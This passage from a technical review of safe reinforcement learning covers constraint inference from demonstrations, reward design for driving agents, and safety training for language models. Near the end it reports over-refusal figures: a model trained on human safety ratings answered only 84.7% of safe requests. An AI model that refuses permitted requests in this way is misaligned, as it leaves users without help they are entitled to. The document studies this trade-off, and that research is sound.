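Some of these labels are wrong, because the unmarked set also contains bad trajectories. The three-route example shows why this may do little damage. If both trajectories in a pair follow S, their predicted costs are equal and the loss is log 2 for any cost function, so the pair has no effect. If one follows S and the other L, training raises the cost of S relative to L. If one follows S and the other M, the half of the hazard that the two routes share cancels out. Comparisons between S and L still give that half a cost, so M's predicted cost can end up between those of S and L.

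The hazard on R is harder to learn. If some unmarked travellers take R and no marked one does, comparing the two groups lowers R's predicted cost, and the learner treats the hazard as safe. Burnwal and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to avoid harms missing from the marked set.

A second loss term encourages the cost network to represent steps from the same five-step fragment in similar ways. Without it, the learned policies had higher costs on five of the six test tasks.

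OSIL also has to manage without a reward. It assumes that the people or agents who produced the unmarked data already earned high returns, so the learner can earn a high return by acting like them. Burnwal and colleagues support this with a theorem. A policy's return is at least that of the unmarked data minus

[2ε/(1 − γ)] × √D.

Here D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action choices in any state, and ε is the largest difference between the value of an action and the average value of its state. The guarantee is loose, since with γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and D = 0.01 it permits a loss of 20 units of return. The algorithm also controls only the average divergence over the recorded states, so the divergence can be larger in rare states.

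The policy minimises the sum of two terms:

−average of log π(a|s) over the unmarked data + α × predicted future cost.

The first term is ordinary imitation. The second penalises the policy for actions that the learned cost function expects to end badly. The penalty weight adapts during training according to

α = ᾱ / average of exp(Q_data − Q_policy),

where ᾱ is a constant and the two Q-values are the predicted future costs of the recorded action and the policy's action. If the policy's actions always seem to cost 1 more than the recorded ones, α rises to 2.7 times ᾱ. If they seem to cost 1 less, it falls to 0.37 times ᾱ.

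Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight depends on the cost of the data rather than on a cost budget. The original problem includes a budget, but neither formula does, so a designer cannot set a limit such as at most 25 collisions.

### Testing OSIL and its assumption about reward

Burnwal and colleagues took their data from DSRL, a public collection of recordings for offline safe learning. Three tasks have speed limits and three involve navigation. For the unmarked set, they kept every trajectory whose reward passed a 50% threshold, whatever its cost. For the marked set, they chose 50 trajectories at random from those that passed the same threshold and were in the top 30% by cost. They then removed the rewards and costs. The table gives the averages.

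| Task | Cost, marked | Cost, unmarked | Return, marked | Return, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 616 | 125 | 4,007 | 2,810 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 155 | 110 | 202 | 158 |
| Ant, speed limit | 460 | 122 | 2,927 | 2,615 |
| PointCircle2 | 248 | 130 | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 84 | 39 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| PointButton1 | 169 | 85 | 30.7 | 27.2 |

Over five training runs per method, OSIL's policies were about as safe as those of an offline learner that received the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8 across the six tasks. Their cost scale sets the fully informed learner at 0, so this ratio compares costs above that learner's level, not total costs. SafeDICE did little better on most tasks than plain imitation of the unmarked set, which is unsurprising because it assumes there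 are no intermediate costs, and these data have them. The comparison did not include SafeMIL.

When the researchers gave OSIL the true cost instead of the learned one, the results were almost the same on the speed tasks and better on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, the learned cost produced safe policies that earned less reward than those trained with the true cost. One possible reason is that the marked trajectories earned more than the unmarked ones on every task in the table, so a learner not given these rewards may treat some efficient behaviour as undesirable.

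On PointCircle2, OSIL became less safe as the number of marked trajectories fell from 50 to 5, but it still did better than the other methods. It also did better than them when a fifth of the marked trajectories were in fact picked at random from the unmarked set.

The assumption about high rewards has not been tested in a comparable way. The researchers enforced it by filtering the data on recorded reward, which isn't possible with unlabelled recordings. Suppose that half of the unmarked travellers take L and the rest take a safe detour with a return of 2. Nothing marks the detour as undesirable, so an agent that imitates them takes each route half the time and earns an average of 4, instead of the 6 it would earn by always taking L.

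In one experiment, Burnwal and colleagues did include low-reward trajectories, and no method learned a safe policy. But they changed both the marked and unmarked sets. The marked trajectories were now both costly and poorly rewarded, while most of the unmarked ones still had high returns. The failure suggests that marked examples need to be chosen carefully, but it doesn't show how OSIL would perform if only the unmarked data included low-reward trajectories. The researchers name their reliance on many high-return trajectories as a key limitation.

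### Labelling the agent's own behaviour

An evaluator who watches the agent during training can label mistakes that don't appear in existing recordings. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, study an agent that is given the reward and the budget but not the cost, which is 1 or 0 at each step. The agent collects trajectories, and the evaluator divides each one into segments and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The algorithm fits a cost function to these labels, trains the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, and repeats the cycle.

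The natural way to fit the cost is to say that a segment's probability of being safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. That product becomes tiny in long segments. With 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, it is about 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every state the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. In the ideal case, the classifier's estimate for each state is

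appearances in safe segments / appearances in all labelled segments.

The algorithm treats the state as unsafe if this estimate is below one half. A truly unsafe state never appears in a correctly labelled safe segment, so its estimate is 0. A safe state, however, can be misclassified. Suppose S and L share their first kilometre and the agent took S on 70% of the labelled trips. The shared road appears in safe segments only 30% of the time, so the algorithm counts it as unsafe.

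If the labels are correct and cover every state, the learned cost can be too high but never too low, so a policy within the budget on the learned cost is also within it on the true cost. Li and colleagues found the opposite error when fitting costs to comparisons, where underestimated costs let unsafe policies pass. Overestimated costs may make the agent avoid useful behaviour. In one environment, performance improved when the budget was raised slightly to compensate, but too large an increase would void the guarantee.

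To save the evaluator's time, the algorithm requests labels only for trajectories that contain enough states the evaluator has not seen. This worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty when each method made roughly 2,000 requests. But it could correct mistakes like the one about the shared road more slowly, because ordinary trips along L soon contain too few unseen states to be labelled.

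The next table compares this method with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, in six of the eleven benchmark environments. For the first three, harm is the percentage of steps that broke the constraint, and the target was zero. For the other three, harm is the average cost per episode, with the budget in brackets.

| Environment | Labels | Return, true cost | Return, learned cost | Harm, true cost | Harm, learned cost |
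|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | whole episode | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Half-Cheetah | whole episode | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Walker | whole episode | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal (40) | each step | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (40) | each step | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (35) | each step | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

The learned cost kept the agent close to the safety target throughout, usually with some loss of return. Chirra and colleagues report that, in seven of the eleven environments, their method achieved about 80% or more of the return of the learner with the true cost. The comparison is strict because it sets their method's average over six runs against the other learner's best single run.

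In the Goal and Push tasks and in three driving scenarios, the evaluator labelled every step. The obstacles in Goal and Push are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so a label on a longer segment would reveal little. In the driving scenarios, an untrained agent was so unsafe that every long segment would have been marked unsafe. The evaluator was a script that read the true cost, not a person, so its per-step labels gave the learner nearly the same information as a known cost, though only on the trajectories chosen for labelling. The results show that accurate labels can replace a cost function, but they don't show how well labels from tired or inconsistent people would work.

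The learned cost can be reused on another robot. The researchers trained it with the Point robot, leaving out readings specific to that robot's body, and then used it for the four-legged Doggo without new labels. Over three runs, Doggo scored 1.20 on the Goal task at a cost of 37, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 41 when it trained on the true cost.

### Reading a limit from an optimal path

With labelled feedback, the agent must do something dangerous, at least in a simulator, before anyone can mark it as undesirable. Constrained inverse optimal control, a method from engineering, avoids this because it looks instead for gains that the expert passed up.

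Suppose an expert chooses a number x, the reward is −(x − 10)², and a hidden rule keeps x at or below 6. The best permitted choice is 6, although the reward would still rise at a rate of 8 if x increased. Something must be pushing back with a strength of 8. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state this idea in general:

- the choice obeys every constraint;
- each constraint pushes back with a strength λ that is never negative;
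- λ is zero unless the choice lies exactly on the constraint's boundary;
- the pull of the reward and the push of the constraints cancel.

For a moving system, further multipliers account for how each action changes later states. An observer who knows the reward can search for a constraint that makes the recorded path satisfy these conditions. The observer could not detect a limit of 12, because the expert would stop at 10 anyway.

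*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) applies this to straight-line constraints and known linear equations of motion. Demonstrations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the method minimises the mismatch. It alternates between estimating the constraints' strengths and estimating their positions. Each step is a standard least-squares problem, which is quick to solve. The method adds constraints one at a time until another would hardly reduce the mismatch.

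In a simulated task with a robotic arm, the method recovered two walls well from a single eight-step demonstration. Papadimitriou and Li also used paths from a more realistic simulation, where the arm drifted slightly from its optimal plan. The inferred walls were still useful, though the mismatch was larger. They had chosen the starting points so that the arm would touch the walls, because the inference can be inaccurate without that contact.

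### Counterfactual KKT: alternatives the expert declined

Many robots have no simple equations of motion, and many constraints are nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues address both problems with Counterfactual KKT, which assumes the reward is known. It uses one neural network to learn how the system moves from safe demonstrations alone, and another to represent the constraint.

The method takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations and adds random noise to the expert's actions, producing 64 variants of each stretch. The learned model predicts where each variant would lead. Each variant's score is the predicted reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward after them, so a variant doesn't score well just by collecting reward quickly and ending in a state where little more is available. If a variant scores higher than the expert's actions under the same model, the method treats it as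 probably forbidden.

A higher-scoring variant can serve as a counterexample because it must break a rule somewhere. If it broke none, the expert could have followed it for 24 steps and then continued in the best permitted way, for a higher return overall. But the expert was already earning the highest return that the rules allow. In the three-route example, the model would predict that S returns 10, and the method would use S as a counterexample. It would never use R, which returns only 2. A marked recording of an accident on R, or an evaluator who saw the agent drive there, would supply the evidence about R that this method cannot generate.

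As with a marked trajectory, we can infer that some step in a generated counterexample is forbidden, but not which one. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the constraint network to give the whole counterexample a high average score. They checked the selected counterexamples against the true constraints in five robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of them contained a forbidden state, and 75% to 100% of all their states were forbidden. On Half-Cheetah, where the robot must not move too far back, none were past the limit on their first step but 83% were on their last, so shorter counterexamples would have left out much of this evidence.

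The network must also satisfy the KKT conditions on the expert's steps. Zhang and colleagues apply a simplified version to one step at a time, because the full conditions made training fail numerically or ruined the reward. The method needed both the counterexamples and the KKT conditions. Trained only on counterexamples, the network ranked states by danger well but rejected every step in a separate test set. Trained only on the KKT conditions, it was usually too permissive and ranked states little better than chance on four of the five tasks. The full method came much closer to accepting the right proportion of steps, but on two tasks it ranked a forbidden state as more dangerous than a permitted one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

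### Comparison with ICSDICE

The main competitor, ICSDICE, is an offline form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning by Quan and colleagues (2024). It compares expert recordings with a second dataset from policies that may break the rules, to find behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's. It therefore needs existing recordings of unsafe behaviour. In the robot tasks, ICSDICE inferred constraints from 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 other steps, while Counterfactual KKT used only the expert steps.

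The table gives the number of violating steps in an episode of 1,000, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | What the constraint limits | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Blocked Ant | speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Blocked Hopper | foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-Cheetah | backward position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

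Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations on every task, though the gap on Half-Cheetah was modest compared with the variation between runs. It earned slightly more reward on Blocked Ant and Blocked Hopper and less on the other three tasks.

In four simulated mazes, each method marked the 15% of the map it rated most dangerous. Its score was the area both marked and forbidden divided by the area that was either, so a perfect map would score 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. A planner using the maps to find routes spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas with Counterfactual KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Some violations came from clipping corners, since even a planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its time in forbidden areas.

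The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To match the procedure for ICSDICE, Zhang and colleagues trained the final robot policies for every method on the 200,000 possibly unsafe steps, after removing those that the learned constraint rejected. A designer who had only safe recordings would need another way to train the policy, and these experiments do not show how well that approach would perform.

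### If the expert or the model is wrong

Inferring constraints from the alternatives an expert declined requires that the expert could not have done better within the rules. Suppose a safe fourth route returns 7, but the expert does not know about it and takes L for a return of 6. The method would mark the fourth route as forbidden. In Scobee and Sastry's model, a small loss of return is weak evidence of a ban, because experts sometimes choose a slightly worse route. Counterfactual KKT, by contrast, selects every variant with a predicted gain, however small.

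The KKT conditions lead to the same kind of error. If the expert in the numerical example is overcautious and chooses 5 when the limit is 6, the reward would still increase beyond 5, so the observer infers a limit of 5. Zhang and colleagues did not test deliberately poor experts, but one of their results fits this pattern. In a simpler experiment, they knew the constraint's formula and had to infer only its threshold from a single demonstration. They obtained −2.98 for Half-Cheetah, very close to the true limit of −3, but −2.05 for Blocked Ant, which would forbid nearly a metre of safe ground if the positions are in metres. They note that the Blocked Ant demonstration satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

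An inaccurate model of motion can cause the method to forbid safe behaviour or miss dangerous behaviour. If the model exaggerates how fast a car can take a bend, a harmless alternative looks better than the expert's route, and the method forbids it. If the model underestimates the gain from a dangerous shortcut, the method discards a useful counterexample. The risk is greatest away from the demonstrations, where the model has no data and the method relies most on its predictions. Some errors do no harm. For example, a model trained without any collisions may predict that a car can drive straight through a wall to the goal, and the method will correctly mark the wall as forbidden.

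Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of model error, but only for constraints with a known formula. For these constraints, under some technical conditions, a small change in the model's parameters causes at most a roughly proportional change in the inferred threshold. The bound does not cover the neural version that they tested against ICSDICE. The evidence for that version is the high proportion of counterexamples that were forbidden. Calculating this proportion requires knowing the true constraint, so a designer who does not know it cannot run the same check on a new system.

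## Driving: written collision penalties and recorded human driving

Researchers who train driving agents can use both known costs and demonstrations, because a simulator can detect every collision and companies have recorded large amounts of careful human driving. Both sources have led to failures, because designers have often set collision penalties far too low and agents that only copy recordings have few examples of how to get out of danger.

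### Converting a collision penalty into a crash rate

A penalty of 10 for a collision means little until one knows what else the agent can gain or lose. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a test that converts the penalty into a crash rate. They compare three trips: the car reaches its destination, it drives normally but crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Most people would rank the successful trip first and the crash last. If the reward function gives the same order, there is some probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

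return if parked = p × return of success + (1 − p) × return of crash.

Driving has the higher expected return when the real chance of success is above p. People make a similar judgement when deciding whether to drive in a snowstorm.

One reward that Knox and colleagues examined comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing an intersection. The agent loses 0.01 at every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing covers 20 metres in 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

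| Trip | Steps | Lost to time | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Parked | 100 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | 0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

Solving the equation gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Counting the half-crossing that ends in the crash, the car travels about 5.6 crossings, or 110 metres, per collision. A car that crashes every 120 metres therefore scores better under this reward than one that never moves.

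The result depends on the time penalty as well as the collision penalty. If the time limit were 60 seconds and nothing else changed, staying parked would incur a penalty of 3 instead of 1. Driving would then be better even with a crash every 50 metres.

### How nine published rewards performed

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. They could calculate the returns for nine of these. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway through the drive scored higher than staying parked, although one of the seven papers was about a racing video game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply.

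One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator released in 2017. Its agent gains 1 for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 for the greatest possible collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a parked car scores 0, so driving would score higher than staying parked at any crash rate.

The other two rewards scored a parked car above a crash, but driving could still score higher than staying parked with very frequent collisions. The threshold was one collision every 110 metres under the intersection reward and one every 1.02 kilometres under a reward for driving among pedestrians. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. Even under the stricter reward, driving could be the better choice for a car that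 crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers.

By that estimate, a drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. The intersection reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to set the same standard. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road and the police do not hear about every minor collision. But these differences are unlikely to explain a roughly 18,000-fold gap.

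A car trained on a reward that fails the test will not necessarily crash. A successful trip has the highest return under all nine rewards, so an agent that can drive safely without losing anything else should do so. The low crash penalty matters when driving safely takes longer. Under the intersection reward, crashing instead of succeeding lowers the return by 10.9, and each second of delay lowers it by 0.05. The agent should therefore accept an extra one-percentage-point chance of crashing to save just over two seconds. Few designers would want that trade, even though the agent would know the exact penalty and could optimise it perfectly.

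### Why the penalties were so low

If an untrained agent crashes whenever it moves, a large collision penalty can teach it to stay still. This gives designers a reason to lower the penalty until the agent starts to drive. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent drove well enough. A penalty chosen this way depends on one learning algorithm at one stage of training, so it may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

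Knox and colleagues argue that designers should choose the proper penalty first and solve the training problem separately. Designers could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to the chosen value as the agent improves.

At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or overtaking. These hints can discourage safe driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these papers in detail. None of the eight separated the hints from the real objective or showed that the hints left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping would.

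Another proposal is to measure every consequence of a trip in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60. Designers can use a figure like this to set a penalty weight that doesn't depend on how well an agent is learning.

Other parts of the reward are harder to quantify. A taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway makes the same average progress as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that good driving depends on the region, weather and type of road, and finds that researchers still give too little attention to reward design.

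A reward learned from demonstrations still needs such checks. The crash-rate test requires only the returns of three trips, so designers can apply it to learned rewards as well as written ones.

### ChauffeurNet: adding crashes to safe recordings

Designers who train a car by imitation don't have to choose a penalty for crashes, but recordings of careful drivers contain hardly any crashes to learn from. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) studied this problem at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. They trained a neural network on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, the planned route, the traffic lights and nearby vehicles, and predicted the car's path over the next two seconds.

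Pure imitation worked for stop signs, red lights and following a lane, but the network could get stuck behind a car parked at the side of a narrow street, or hit it. Small errors also built up, as they tend to in pure imitation, and the network had no examples of how to recover.

Bansal and colleagues created the missing examples by altering the recordings. They moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path from the original starting point through the new position to the original end point. Some of these paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The researchers kept them so that the network would encounter collisions during training.

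They also added a collision loss, a written penalty on the predicted path. For every point on the map, the algorithm multiplies the predicted probability that the car will cover that point by 1 if another object is there and by 0 otherwise. The loss is the average of these products. A similar loss penalises any overlap with ground outside the road.

The collision loss would have little effect on the original recordings alone, because once the network has learned to predict paths close to the human's, those paths no longer overlap with anything and the loss is near zero. The altered paths keep producing collisions to penalise, without the agent having to practise in a simulator.

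The altered paths also create a conflict, because the imitation loss rewards the network for copying a path even if that path hits a car. Bansal and colleagues tried halving the weight on imitation, and also tried switching imitation off for a random half of the examples, which they call imitation dropout. They tested each version in 20 simulated scenarios of each kind.

| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered after starting off course |
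|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half | none |
| With altered paths | about half | at least half |
| With altered paths and written losses | about half | at least half |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | about half | all |
| The same, with imitation dropout | 10% | all |

The written losses therefore made little difference to collisions with the parked car until the researchers also used imitation dropout. The test had only 20 runs, covering four locations at five starting speeds, so a 10% collision rate means two collisions. At the highest speeds, even a perfect driver might not have avoided the parked car.

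Imitation dropout was not better in every situation. When the car came up behind a much slower vehicle, the version with dropout sometimes tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. The version with half-weight imitation did better in these cases.

The results also show that how accurately a model copies human driving is a poor measure of how safely it drives. On ordinary recordings, the pure imitator predicted the human's path more accurately than the final model, although it drove much worse when its own predictions controlled the car. Bansal and colleagues used the final model to drive a real car but acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

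### Imitation with a simple safety reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, went further by letting the agent make its own mistakes in a simulator. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behavioural cloning, a basic form of imitation, with soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm that SafeQIL also uses. Apart from SAC's usual bonus for randomness, the agent maximises

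expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions.

Here λ is the weight on imitation, not on a cost. The reward covers only two dangers:

- The collision term is zero while the nearest vehicle is more than a metre away, and falls steadily to −1 on contact.
- The off-road term is zero until the car comes within a metre of the road's edge. It falls to −1 at the edge and to −2 a metre beyond it.

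On its own, this reward has the opposite fault to CARLA's. A safely parked car scores zero, the same as a perfect trip, so any risk of a crash makes parking the better choice. The imitation term gives the agent a reason to drive, and to drive as people do, so the designers did not have to write rewards for progress, comfort or courtesy.

Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. A classifier rated how difficult each segment was by predicting whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss in it. The table gives results for agents trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is the distance the agent covered relative to the human driver's distance. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains agents in the simulator, unlike plain imitation.

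| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward only (SAC) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the better of the two imitators. Across all segments, MGAIL covered more distance and failed slightly less often, although the difference in failures was about as large as the variation between the three training runs. The safety reward was therefore most useful in rare and dangerous situations. Adding a small reward for progress made the combined agent travel farther with little loss of safety, but a large one worsened its performance.

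The choice of recordings mattered about as much as the penalty. Training plain imitation on the most difficult tenth of the dataset, rather than all of it, cut its failure rate on the hardest segments from 9.74% to 5.79%, a 41% reduction without any written penalty.

Lu and colleagues also classified 40 failures from each of the two leading methods. MGAIL clipped another object in 16 cases and the combined method did so in 8. MGAIL left the road in 8 cases and the combined method in 2. But moving into another lane caused 7 of the combined method's collisions and none of MGAIL's. The written reward contains no rule about lanes, so the agent could learn to respect them only by imitation.

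Another vehicle hit the agent's car in 15 more of the combined method's failures and 6 of MGAIL's. The simulator's other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and cannot brake when the agent does something unexpected. Drivers who could react would probably avoid some of these collisions, although a car that slows down without warning can also cause a crash on a real road.

The safety reward also includes a hint of the kind that Knox and colleagues criticise, because it penalises driving half a metre from a parked car, which does no harm in itself. The hint helped in these tests, as a small safety margin improved performance and the gradual penalty led to fewer failures than a simple −1 for each accident. The researchers still had to choose the balance between imitation and safety by trial and error, and they suggested making safety an explicit constraint in future work.

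ChauffeurNet and BC-SAC were research models from 2018 and 2022, so their failure rates are not evidence about the self-driving cars now on the road.

### Speed and distance limits on the motorway

Constraint inference is meant to save designers from writing even a simple safety penalty. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes driving tasks based on HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They divided the recordings into 3,041 short scenarios. In each, the agent controls one car and the other cars follow their recorded paths.

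As in the benchmark's robot tasks, the demonstrations came from agents trained to obey limits the researchers had chosen. In the driving experiment, these were a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and a minimum gap of 20 metres. The human recordings provided only the surrounding traffic, so the experiment did not recover the limits that the human drivers were following.

The table shows how often the policies that each inference method produced broke the limits.

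| Method | Speed limit | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 14% | 19% |
| Plain classifier | 33% | 33% |
| Maximum entropy | 31% | 41% |
| Variational | 24% | 31% |

The adversarial method broke the limits least often but drove off the road much more often than the other methods. Its average reward before any violation was −19 on the speed task and −17 on the distance task, while the others averaged between −1 and 5. None of the methods reliably prevented collisions, especially on the distance task. When the demonstrating agents obeyed both limits at once, the violation rates stayed about the same, but the learned policies earned much less reward.

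Designers could easily have written these limits directly, because each is a single inequality and the agent observes its speed and its distance from nearby vehicles. The researchers had written both limits to train the demonstrating agents.

Realistic speed limits were harder to choose. Liu and colleagues tried 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to the limits in most countries. But the recordings came from roads without a speed limit, and in many scenarios the car started above the chosen limit, so the agent had broken it before it could act.

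The researchers also tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres. The 60-metre gap matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front at 30 metres per second, roughly the average speed in the data. Even agents given these limits often drove off the road to keep their distance. The researchers settled on 20 metres, which is only two-thirds of a second at that speed. They chose limits that made the benchmark workable, so the numbers are not a guide to safe driving.

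Inferring limits would be more valuable when they change with the circumstances. Liu and colleagues note that people tend to leave more room around trucks and drive more slowly on crowded roads. Recovering one fixed speed or distance does not show that a method could learn these habits.

### A learned cost for leaving the lane

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a smaller experiment, compares a written reward and a learned cost on the same task. It applies the method of Hugessen and colleagues to Duckietown, a model town for small robot cars. The designers rewarded the agent for speed, and it had to learn from demonstrations the cost of leaving the right-hand lane. A steering program, not a person, provided the demonstrations.

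In simulation, agents trained on a hand-designed reward stayed in the lane but hardly moved. The penalty for poor lane-keeping seems to have outweighed the benefit of driving forward, the reverse of the problem Knox and colleagues found. Agents with the learned cost drove well around the track. On the larger of two loops, they spent nearly twice as much time in the correct lane as agents rewarded only for speed, though less than the agents that hardly moved. The best policy trained on the small loop also drove a real robot for a few laps, without special preparation for the change from simulation.

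The experiment tested only one hand-designed reward, and another choice of weights might have worked better. The rule was also easy to write, since the steering program already used the exact position of the lane. The demonstrations mainly saved the designers from deciding how to weigh speed against staying in the lane.

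## Language models: written rules, labelled harm and example answers

A simulator can detect a collision, but there is no comparable signal when a chatbot explains how to launder money. The harm depends on what the text means, so designers who want to train a language model on a cost have to build a way to measure it.

The rest of the framework also applies to language models. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. The language model is the policy, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. In practice, developers usually score whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then use an algorithm such as PPO to train the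 language model to produce high-scoring answers, and penalise its KL divergence from the original model to keep the two similar.

Information about safety can enter this process in three ways.

| Source | What the learner receives | Status of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | a grader's score for each new answer | known, apart from the grader's mistakes |
| Labels of harm | a score from a model fitted to people's judgements | estimated |
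| Example answers | text to imitate | unobserved |

Methods that learn from labelled harm lie between penalising known costs and learning from demonstrations, like the robotics methods that learn from marked trajectories. People label the answers without writing down a cost function, so the cost is not known in the way a collision penalty is. The labels also differ from demonstrations of what a careful person did, because they judge answers that a careful person might never have written.

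### Written rules and a grader

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned a safety policy into a reward. The policy sorted requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those, such as requests about self-harm, that it should decline with sympathy. They broke the rules for a good answer into short statements that are either true or false, such as that the answer contains an apology, or that it criticises the user. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for an answer is

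helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of them, and each w is a weight.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to ranked answers rather than choosing them by hand. For each training request, they generated four answers of different quality and used the rules to rank them. They then looked for weights that, as far as possible, made each answer's total reward at least 1 higher than that of any answer ranked below it. Suppose a request calls for a refusal. An answer with the prohibited information has a helpfulness score of 3, and a short refusal has a score of 0. A weight of −3 on prohibited content and 2 on an ideal refusal would give totals of 0 and 2, so the refusal would score higher by more than the required 1. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve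 the grader's instructions.

The researchers compared this model with one trained only to be helpful and one whose reward model also learned from human ratings of safety. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without prohibited content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
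| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they give the best balance between the two columns. A developer who cannot accept any prohibited content might still choose the model trained on human ratings. The test included only 70 requests that called for a refusal, but a larger test gave similar results. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 classified as safe 86% of answers from the helpful-only model, 99% from the model trained on human ratings and 95% from the model trained with written rules.

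How well a written rule works depends on the grader that applies it. On the labelled answers, the largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. Models trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

### Safe RLHF

Human raters who must give each answer one overall score have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Raters marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then compared answers to the same request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

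The researchers fitted a reward model R to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model C to the harm judgements. Comparisons alone cannot fix the level of a cost, so they added the safety labels. For a pair in which answer a is more harmful than answer b, the cost model minimises

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a C(a)) − log σ(s_b C(b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and s is 1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks the two answers correctly. The others push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

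Ideally, every answer the model could give would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce and limited the average instead. For a request x and an answer y, the problem is:

maximise over π: E[ R(x, y) ]

subject to: E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

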